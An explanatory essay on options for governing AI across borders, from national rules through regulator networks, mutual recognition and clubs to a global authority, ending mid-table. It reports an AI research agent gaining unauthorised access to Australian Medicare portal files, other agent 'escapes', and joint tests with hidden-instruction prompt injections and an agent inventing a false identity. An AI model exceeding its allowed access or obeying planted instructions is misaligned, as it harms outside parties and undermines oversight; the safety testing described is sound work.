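# Options between national AI regulation and a single global AI authority

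## Why national rules fall short, and what lies between them and a global authority

International AI governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments deal with artificial intelligence across borders. Most binding rules on AI are national or come from the European Union (EU), whose law applies in 27 countries. A single global authority would be one international body with power to set AI rules, check compliance and act on breaches in all member states. Politicians, researchers and company heads have proposed versions of it, but no group of governments has yet built one. Under arrangements between these two, countries keep most of their powers and share or trade a few of them. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks have worked this way for decades.

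### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU has the broadest law. Its AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Makers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine these firms since August 2026. This summer legislators postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028 (The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) has the full timetable). The United States has no general federal AI law. States have passed their own laws, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override them without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy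 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The main federal safety commitments for the leading companies are in a voluntary accord that six of them signed at the White House in September 2026. China combines strong state control with private firms that in effect serve state objectives, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research centre. Under measures Chinese regulators issued in 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator.

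The US government currently has the White House accord in place of a safety law for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time). Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies accepted. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,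 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). It has no penalties, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the text does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

The six companies set dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

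### Harm abroad, escape abroad and rules that collide

Cross-border harm, which economists call an externality, is damage that falls on people outside the country whose rules allowed it. In June 2026 OpenAI's research team used an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried several techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September by emailing a general government mailbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so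 the damage seems to have been slight. But it was up to an American company and American lawmakers to decide how closely a developer must supervise its agents during research, which could have prevented the damage, and how fast it must report a breach. Australia could investigate afterwards and consider whether anyone had committed an offence.

Suppose a testing rule would cost a country's firms $10 million a year and prevent $4 million of damage at home and $20 million abroad. The rule would benefit the world as a whole, but a government that counts only its own citizens' gains and losses will reject it.

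Governments with large markets can pressure AI developers on their own, while those with smaller markets have less leverage. The European Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over similar incidents this summer, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales. But even the EU's authority over these incidents is uncertain, because they happened during testing and the AI Act has exemptions for research.

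Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* why this is easier with digital products. Customs officers can seize a car at the port, but a company can do the regulated work in one country and deliver the result to another over the internet. They give the example of Google Books, which scanned books in the United States, where the "fair use" exception in copyright law protected it. Europeans could use the service even though scanning the same books in Europe might have made Google liable. An AI developer could similarly train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

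The best-documented AI case concerns compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. As the United States tightened its ban on selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of those chips. The American rules appeared to let Chinese firms use foreign data centres to rent time on chips they could not lawfully buy, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The US Commerce Department moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need a licence to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, and exporters need one to send the chips to those four countries or to Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

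This was an export control, however, and the firms that went abroad were chip customers. It is less clear that developers relocate to escape safety rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that they might, but does not name one that has. Lancieri and colleagues regard evasion as fairly rare, partly because firms know that a government can respond by extending its law to conduct abroad. But they also see an incentive for countries to attract companies with light rules, because the host country keeps the jobs and tax revenue while other countries bear some of the downsides. They interpret Ireland's position within the EU this way.

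Extending national law abroad also burdens firms with conflicting rules. If several governments do it, a product falls under several sets of duties, and its maker can no longer avoid them by moving offices. American states show the problem on a smaller scale. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, complained on 1 December that some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it may collect to do so, and that states may also define AI products differently (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A chatbot maker could then be covered by one state's law but not by a similar law in a neighboring state.

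It is hard to say how much this costs. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This figure is weak evidence because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the economist assumes will follow (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The argument that complexity hurts small companies most seems stronger. Marwala and Schruers both make it, and Marwala adds that complexity can entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers for dozens of regimes.

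Cross-border harm and regulatory arbitrage are reasons for countries to share a minimum level of strictness. The cost of conflicting rules is a reason for them to share a common rule, even a weak one. So a company and a safety campaigner who both call for international consistency may want opposite things.

### Writing, checking and enforcing

Every regulatory regime involves writing rules, checking whether firms follow them, and enforcing them when firms do not. Checking often means conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or firm meets a rule. Different bodies can handle different tasks, and countries can share one task while keeping the others national.

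The EU already divides the tasks of regulation within a single law, the AI Act. Legislators wrote the Act, and European standards organisations are drafting the technical standards that go with it. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the newest ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office alone supervises some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can now carry out inspections. These tasks have also advanced at different speeds. Legislators settled the high-risk rules in 2024 but later postponed them. According to The Legal 500, the official reasons were delays in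 the standards and the national authorities, without which it would have been hard to check compliance.

Under the White House accord, all three tasks stay with the companies. They meet to agree standards, they have undertaken to hire the auditors, and committees of their own boards review the findings. The American chip rule is at the other extreme, since one government wrote it, issues the licences and punishes violations, including those in Malaysia or Singapore. It can do so because data centres there depend on chips under American control. Few other governments have similar leverage.

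### The options side by side

Applying the same rule under each arrangement shows how they differ. Suppose that Canada and Japan both want developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

With purely national rules, each country writes its own test, examines developers itself and punishes failures in its own market. In coordinated separate regimes, countries keep their own rules and powers but share information or methods, or coordinate timing. Two regulators might, for example, run their tests in the same month and swap results. Mutual recognition goes further, with each country agreeing to accept the other's rules, or the other's conformity assessment, in place of its own. In the narrow version, a Japanese laboratory tests a model against Canada's rules and Canada accepts the certificate. In the wide version, Canada admits any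 model that is lawful in Japan.

Partial harmonisation makes some rules common, often as a minimum, and leaves the rest to each country. Canada and Japan, for example, might adopt the same test for biological risk while keeping their own privacy and copyright laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would work similarly among American states. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law.

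Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies that a country's oversight is adequate, rather than certifying firms or models. Its inspectors would check whether Canada's regulator has the legal authority, staff and access to run the biological test properly, and the regulator would test the models. A club is an agreement among some states that gives members benefits and withholds them from outsiders. For example, Canada, Japan and a few others could promise one another easy access to advanced chips, on condition that each member requires the test.

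Matched commitments are for states that do not trust each other. The United States and China, for example, might each agree to require the test as long as the other does, while watching for cheating and being ready to withdraw. A single global authority would write the test, send inspectors and penalise the developer in any member state.

| Option | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces | What a state gives up |
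|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely national rules | Each state | Each state | Each state | No legal power, though it remains exposed to harm from abroad |
| Coordinated separate regimes | Each state, with shared methods or timing | Each state, with shared findings | Each state | Some secrecy and staff time |
| Mutual recognition | Each state | The exporting state, or testing bodies it approves | Each state, on its own market | Its own test of foreign products; in the wide version, its own rules for them |
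| Partial harmonisation | States jointly for the common part, each state for the rest | Usually each state | Usually each state | Freedom to depart from the common part, or to go below the minimum |
| Certified countries | An international body for the standard of oversight, each state for firms | The international body checks states; states check firms | States against firms; other states can shut out the products of uncertified countries | The last word on whether its oversight is good enough |
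| Clubs | The members | The members, or a body they set up | The members, by withholding benefits | Freedom to depart from club rules, and some dealings with outsiders |
| Matched commitments between rivals | The rivals, by treaty or parallel promises | Each rival watches the other, sometimes with agreed inspections | Each rival, by ending its own restraint | A course of action, for as long as the other side also abstains |
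| Single global authority | The authority | The authority | The authority | The last word on all three tasks |

The rows run from less to more international control, but only roughly. A country that accepts foreign rules through wide mutual recognition may have no say in how its partner changes them, whereas a club member usually has a vote. Some governments could therefore feel they give up less by joining a club, even though it looks more ambitious.

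### An older map of the same ground

Most of these options are much older than the debate about AI. In 2013 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, published *International Regulatory Co-operation*, a staff study that sorts existing practice into eleven forms. The most formal is integration through joint or supranational institutions, as in the EU. The next five are negotiated treaties, standing regulatory partnerships between countries, intergovernmental organisations, regional trade agreements with regulatory provisions, and mutual recognition agreements. The five looser forms are networks of national regulators, domestic requirements to consider other countries' rules when drafting new ones, adoption of international standards, non-binding principles or codes ("soft law"), and exchange of information.

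Coordinated separate regimes correspond to several of the OECD's looser forms, and partial harmonisation can come about through treaties, trade agreements or shared standards. The match is imperfect, partly because the OECD sorted by legal form, and we can know that two countries have a treaty without knowing who inspects whom. The list also suits trading partners better than adversaries. Rivals who verify each other's restraint fit only if "negotiated treaties" is stretched towards arms control.

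Countries can combine these options, and usually do. Members of a club can harmonise a few rules among themselves and recognise one another's tests for everything else. Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and proposes a similar mixture for AI: mutual recognition of core safety standards, national laws that follow international technical standards, and market access only for developers who keep auditable records of how they train and test their models. A government can also vary the arrangement by risk, a choice economists have studied in models of regulatory cooperation. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none ranked above the others.

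Lancieri and colleagues expect something similar, if less orderly. They doubt that the United States or the EU will fully harmonise its AI rules with others or impose them on the world, and foresee fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. CERRE recommends that the EU seek such cooperation with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, which already favour common rules and non-binding agreements.

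## Do proposals for a global body, a pause or compute controls leave out other options?

The arrangements between national rules and a single global authority rarely make headlines, and one complaint about the AI debate is that it skips over them. Set out as an argument, the complaint is this:

1. Debate about governing AI across borders centres on a few large proposals: a global body, a pause, or a common regime for controlling compute.
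2. Workable options lie between these proposals and purely national rules.
3. Those options get too little attention.
4. So the debate is badly framed.

Judging whether the options in between work means examining their record in AI and in fields such as aviation and banking. Claims about which options people discuss or neglect are easier to test, because politicians, companies and researchers have put their proposals in writing.

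### Bodies, rules and instruments

The complaint groups together three different kinds of proposal. A global body is an institution. A pause is a rule that developers must stop training or releasing certain systems for a time. Compute controls are a way to enforce a rule by tracking or withholding the chips that developers need. Governments can adopt any of them without the others. American export controls on chips, for example, involve neither a pause nor an international body. A global body might let every developer continue as long as its models pass a test, and two rival states could agree to a pause and monitor each other without founding a body.

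A pause can be national. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers would also have to stop work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a model review process. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Republican-controlled Congress, according to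 the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

One legislature would write this rule and one national agency would check and enforce it, so it is a purely national measure, though a very strict one. Like other national measures, it has the weakness that a developer in another country could carry on. The sponsors would address this by making it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Their summary does not mention a global authority. Supporters of the bill could fairly say that they already favour several of the options between national regulation and a global authority.

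### What the calls for a global body ask for

The best-known call for a global body is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Under OpenAI's plan, any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. This comes close to a single global authority for those projects. The power to restrict deployment goes further than the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot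 shut down a reactor.

The founders kept the plan narrow. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI system may say. The founders also considered options short of a global body, but treated them as steps towards one. Companies could first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then implement those requirements.

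Their essay also combines the three kinds of proposal. Besides the agency, the founders suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year, and they thought tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme enforceable. They opposed stopping development altogether, which they thought would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. The growth limit resembles the slowdown that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

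Politicians soon took up the idea of a global body, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the IAEA proposal within weeks, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024). Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also wanted a new international institution. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) lists the IAEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the models that Guterres, Sunak and Altman had in mind. The IPCC summarises climate research for governments and has no inspectors or power to make rules. A global body could therefore be anything from a panel of scientists to an inspectorate with power over companies, and a panel of scientists is compatible with every option in between.

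The idea returned in September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The appeal itself, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is more cautious. Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, which would amount to coordination with partial harmonisation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.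 They do not propose that it impose penalties.

Twenty-two leaders initially signed, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

Two months later, Guterres made a different kind of call. On 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted, he asked member states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Express Tribune. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency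 requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone.

This does not make clear who would do the overseeing. One UN agency could, but so could national safety institutes that review each other's work, or private evaluators that governments accredit. Shortly before the summit, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the plan in the narrower sense. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said, but a framework countries can use to build up their own national AI safety infrastructure (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Guterres also told the summit that the framework could strengthen national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model, through comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global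 AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Together, these remarks describe separate national regimes that coordinate and share a few rules.

Guterres may still support a global institution. In September he welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and urged states to explore the institution it describes, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The November call may have been what the occasion allowed. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, and there is no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

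Others at Bridgetown raised narrower ideas. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message that countries should make market access conditional on accepting the principles in the Paris Call, an arrangement that would create a club. The Paris Call is a declaration signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted sales of foreign models to include the buyer's right to cut them off in an emergency. A small state could try to obtain this right through its own law or contracts. Participants also proposed sharing compute through regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

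Three news reports gave the idea of a world body more prominence than the signatories and speakers did. Anews put the body in its headline about the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, although the appeal mentions it last and only as something to explore. The Hindustan Times called such a body the most significant proposal. An AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" before mentioning the more modest measures that Guterres had suggested as a start. Someone who read only the headlines and opening lines could conclude that the choice is between a world regulator and nothing. However, all three reports described the narrower proposals further down, and three articles are thin evidence about a whole debate.

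### What researchers have written

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already asking whether AI needs one international institution or many. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single body with a fragmented set of them. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study of an organisation that China has proposed, the 2020 paper found that fragmentation has costs but also benefits, since competing forums can experiment and adapt. But the field was still small, and complaints of neglect were largely justified as late as April 2023. That month, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that scholars of politics and international relations had focused more on applications of AI than on the emerging architecture of global regulation.

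OpenAI's founders published their essay a month later, and many papers followed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, described four possible institutions: an expert commission to build agreement about opportunities and risks, a governance organisation to set safety standards and help countries follow them, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint research project on safety. Only the governance organisation looks like a regulator, and the paper describes monitoring compliance as something it might do. By September 2023 there were enough proposals for a literature review, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), which sorted them into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, coordination of policy and regulation, and enforcement of standards or restrictions.

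In March 2024 Klein and Patrick reported that the search for a single institutional solution "has faded". They thought AI raised too many kinds of problems, involving too many kinds of actors, for any one body to manage in such a difficult geopolitical climate. They expected a regime complex instead. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced that term in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, and according to Guey and colleagues it is now the standard description of AI governance.

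Climate policy shows how a regime complex works. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is the main treaty, and a separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol, deals with gases that damage the ozone layer. The IPCC assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects, and C40, a network of large cities, makes its own commitments. None of these can give orders to the others. Klein and Patrick think copying this for AI would let different bodies work on military uses and on access for poor countries at the same time, each with the members its task needs. In their view, governments could also begin with non-binding agreements while treaties are out of reach.

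They also acknowledge that when no one is in charge, institutions can duplicate one another's work and still leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. A state that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival. They see cyberspace as a warning, because discord among major powers there produced extreme fragmentation.

Roberts and colleagues, writing at about the same time, responded to calls for new international institutions by proposing to strengthen existing ones instead. They thought that a new AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency generally did not fit current geopolitical realities. But they call the existing institutions a "weak" regime complex because they mostly work in isolation. They also report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted the AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency,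 had worked with UNESCO to put its tools into practice.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues named Guterres and OpenAI's founders as the most prominent advocates of centralising AI governance and called such efforts "premature and ill-suited". They prefer a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, which has no central governing body and routes traffic around failures. Some efforts within this network would overlap, but they think this is useful because some can then fail while others succeed. They called centralisation premature in February 2025, before AI agents broke into outside systems this summer, and readers alarmed by those incidents might want to revisit that judgement.

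The broadest evidence on how much AI governance already exists comes from Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, who in 2025 coded the features of more than a hundred institutions involved in it. According to the summary by Guey and colleagues, they found a field without a hierarchy, concentrated in Europe, in which the institutions differ only weakly in what they do. The count gives little indication of whether these institutions change what developers do, because a body that has published a list of principles can appear in such an inventory beside one with legal powers.

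This literature leans towards institutions. Its main question is how many international bodies there should be and how to connect them. Maas and Villalobos, for example, reviewed models for new international organisations. Such a review would naturally pass over mutual recognition, which two countries can agree on without founding an organisation. Marwala has proposed mutual recognition for AI, but it may be the option that most deserves more attention.

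### Overlooked, or considered and turned down?

Someone who proposes a global authority without discussing mutual recognition may never have heard of it, or may have judged it too weak. Publicizing mutual recognition helps only in the first case. An advocate who believes that a single reckless developer, anywhere, could cause a catastrophe will find any arrangement inadequate if it leaves some countries out or relies on each country to enforce its own rules, however well it works on average. OpenAI's founders seem to have reasoned this way when they put voluntary and national measures first and an international authority at the end. Disagreement with them is over how dangerous AI is and how much protection the weaker options provide.

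The claim that other options get too little attention has been wrong about researchers since 2023, except perhaps for agreements directly between national regulators. If anything, the scholars cited here have considered a single authority and mostly rejected it, at least for now. The claim is probably half right about public debate. The few news reports above favour the most dramatic proposal, but the politicians they cover were also discussing common standards, incident reports and conditions on market access at the same events. Many governments are also new to the whole subject, so a global body is as unfamiliar to them as the other options. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica).

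A global body, a pause and compute controls attract the most notice in the debate, but the proposals themselves are more varied. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would be national law, the framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown could rely on national regulators, and the plan from OpenAI's founders starts with voluntary steps by companies.

The claim that the debate is badly framed is only partly right. The people making the main proposals have generally not forgotten the options between national regulation and a global authority. But it is misleading to present a global body, a pause and compute controls as competing answers to one question. A government that has chosen a pause still has to decide whether to adopt it alone, with allies or by agreement with a rival, and who will check that developers have stopped.

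## Separate national regimes that coordinate

In coordinated separate regimes, states keep all their powers over AI and promise one another only some mix of sharing information, testing together, aligning their methods and warning the others when they find a danger. In the earlier example of Canada and Japan, the two regulators might agree on how to word their biological-weapons tests, exchange results and alert each other when a model fails.

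States that coordinate owe each other information and effort, but their legislatures can still write whatever laws they like. If Canada signed a coordination agreement, a developer's legal duties there would not change as a result. Countries often act alike without agreeing to coordinate. Two legislatures may copy the same foreign statute or react in the same way to the same scandal, and either can later change course without any obligation to notify the other. Common rules bind states more tightly than coordination does, because a state that has agreed to a minimum standard must change its law if the law falls short. If Canada later accepted a Japanese test result in place of its own, that would be mutual recognition.

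The promise to coordinate is limited enough that even rivals could make it. The United States and China, for example, could set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. But the promise is also easy to break, and much of the debate about this option is over how much countries can rely on it when a partner would rather not keep it.

### Regulators who can persuade but not command

Officials in other fields have cooperated on these terms for decades. In *A New World Order*, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter describes securities regulators, environmental inspectors and competition officials who deal directly with their foreign counterparts instead of leaving everything to diplomats. She distinguishes between information networks, whose members exchange knowledge, enforcement networks, whose members help one another apply the law, and harmonisation networks, whose members bring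 national rules closer together. Within a network, officials have only "soft" power, meaning that they can inform and persuade their colleagues but cannot give them orders. Those colleagues then use the "hard" power that their own country's law gives them at home.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has worked this way since the early 1980s. It signed memoranda with foreign regulators and ran courses that trained hundreds of their staff each year. When a foreign agency lacked the legal power to cooperate, the SEC generally asked it to seek new legislation. Many countries were building new regulatory systems and wanted a model to copy. But the method depended partly on the SEC's dominance. In competition law, where the European Commission was a strong rival to American officials, some countries followed the American model and others the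 European one. Slaughter acknowledges that she is generalising from clusters of examples and cannot support her claims systematically.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2011) argues in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* that networks of regulators are suited to coordination problems, in which everyone gains by doing the same thing and nobody gains by deviating. Agreeing on a shared format for reporting AI incidents would be one such problem. Networks do worse with distributive problems, in which all parties want an agreement but prefer different terms, and with enforcement problems, in which a state can gain by breaking the agreement while others keep it. A government that quietly relaxed its supervision to attract AI developers would create an enforcement problem.

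Verdier finds that networks of financial regulators tend to drop any provision that a member objects to and to word the rest in general terms. Some states then fall short of the standard to gain a competitive advantage, and the network cannot monitor or punish them. After the 2008 financial crisis, many commentators agreed that networks had been disappointing on bank capital requirements. Regulators did much better at helping with one another's securities and competition investigations, where each could refuse to help.

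If Verdier is right, AI regulators should find it easy to agree on how to test a model and hard to agree on anything that requires one of them to give up an advantage. The record since 2024 fits this fairly well.

### What the AI institutes have done together

The main AI example is a network of government institutes, most of which test AI models and have no power to regulate them. Ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

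Members have published results from three rounds of joint testing. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The second round, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the safety of chatbots in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise.

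The second round showed why testing safety only in English is not enough. Singapore ran the language tests on its own platform and wrote the guide for markers, while institutes elsewhere marked answers in their own languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), includes separate analyses of Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and other languages. The Kenyan markers found models that answered a harmful request in Kiswahili with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway, which an English-speaking tester would probably have missed.

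The third round is the best documented, in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For Singapore's strand, the institutes assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They also built simulated tools, such as file readers and payment functions, so that an agent could misbehave without harming anyone.

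The tasks came in three types. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent should have refused. In the second, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third, the request was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as publishing a batch of posts that included a password.

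Two unnamed models acted as agents. The larger one, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are private, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller one, whose weights are public, averaged about 23%. In the earlier chatbot round, pass rates in the best categories had reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but agents seem to have been much harder to keep safe than chatbots.

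These figures are not enough to rank models or languages. The researchers ran each combination of model and language once, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate near 50% by roughly eight percentage points either way. Agents also failed some tasks because they could not operate their tools, even though they had done nothing dangerous. Some agents noticed that the setting was artificial, and one invented a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

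The institutes wanted to learn how to test, and they found a problem with automatic grading. Testers often ask a second AI model to grade the first one's behaviour, because human markers are slow and expensive. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human markers. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A country that relied on automatic grading in a language its staff could not read might therefore believe a model was safer than it was.

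Dividing the work also let institutes vary the method. France rewrote the judge's instructions and tried them with a different model. Korea changed a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety. One institute could have done all this alone, but it would have needed fluent speakers of nine languages.

Adan and colleagues examined the institutes' roles in joint testing and found that those leading a round also ran the models. In the third round, Australia, France, Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored the answers with its own tools. The records contain no instance of Kenya or Canada running a model in any round, and do not show whether that was their choice. A country in that position learns something from joint testing,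 but might not be able to repeat the tests if the others stopped inviting it.

In July 2026, 20 months after its founding, the network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It advises independent evaluators on automated tests, including how to define what they are measuring, choose suitable existing tests and get the best performance out of a model. It doesn't cover testing agents, deliberately trying to break a model's safeguards, or studying how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which are the subjects that matter most after this summer's break-ins by AI agents. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

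This is good technical work on a problem where everyone's interests align, but it gives a regulator little to act on. The third round did not identify the models, and the guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

Some members have also signed agreements with one another in 2026. Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership in October, according to the governments' statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum on 8 July, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes Britain's memorandum with Australia, which links AISI to a newly created Australian institute.

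| Agreement | Information | Testing and methods | Staff and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
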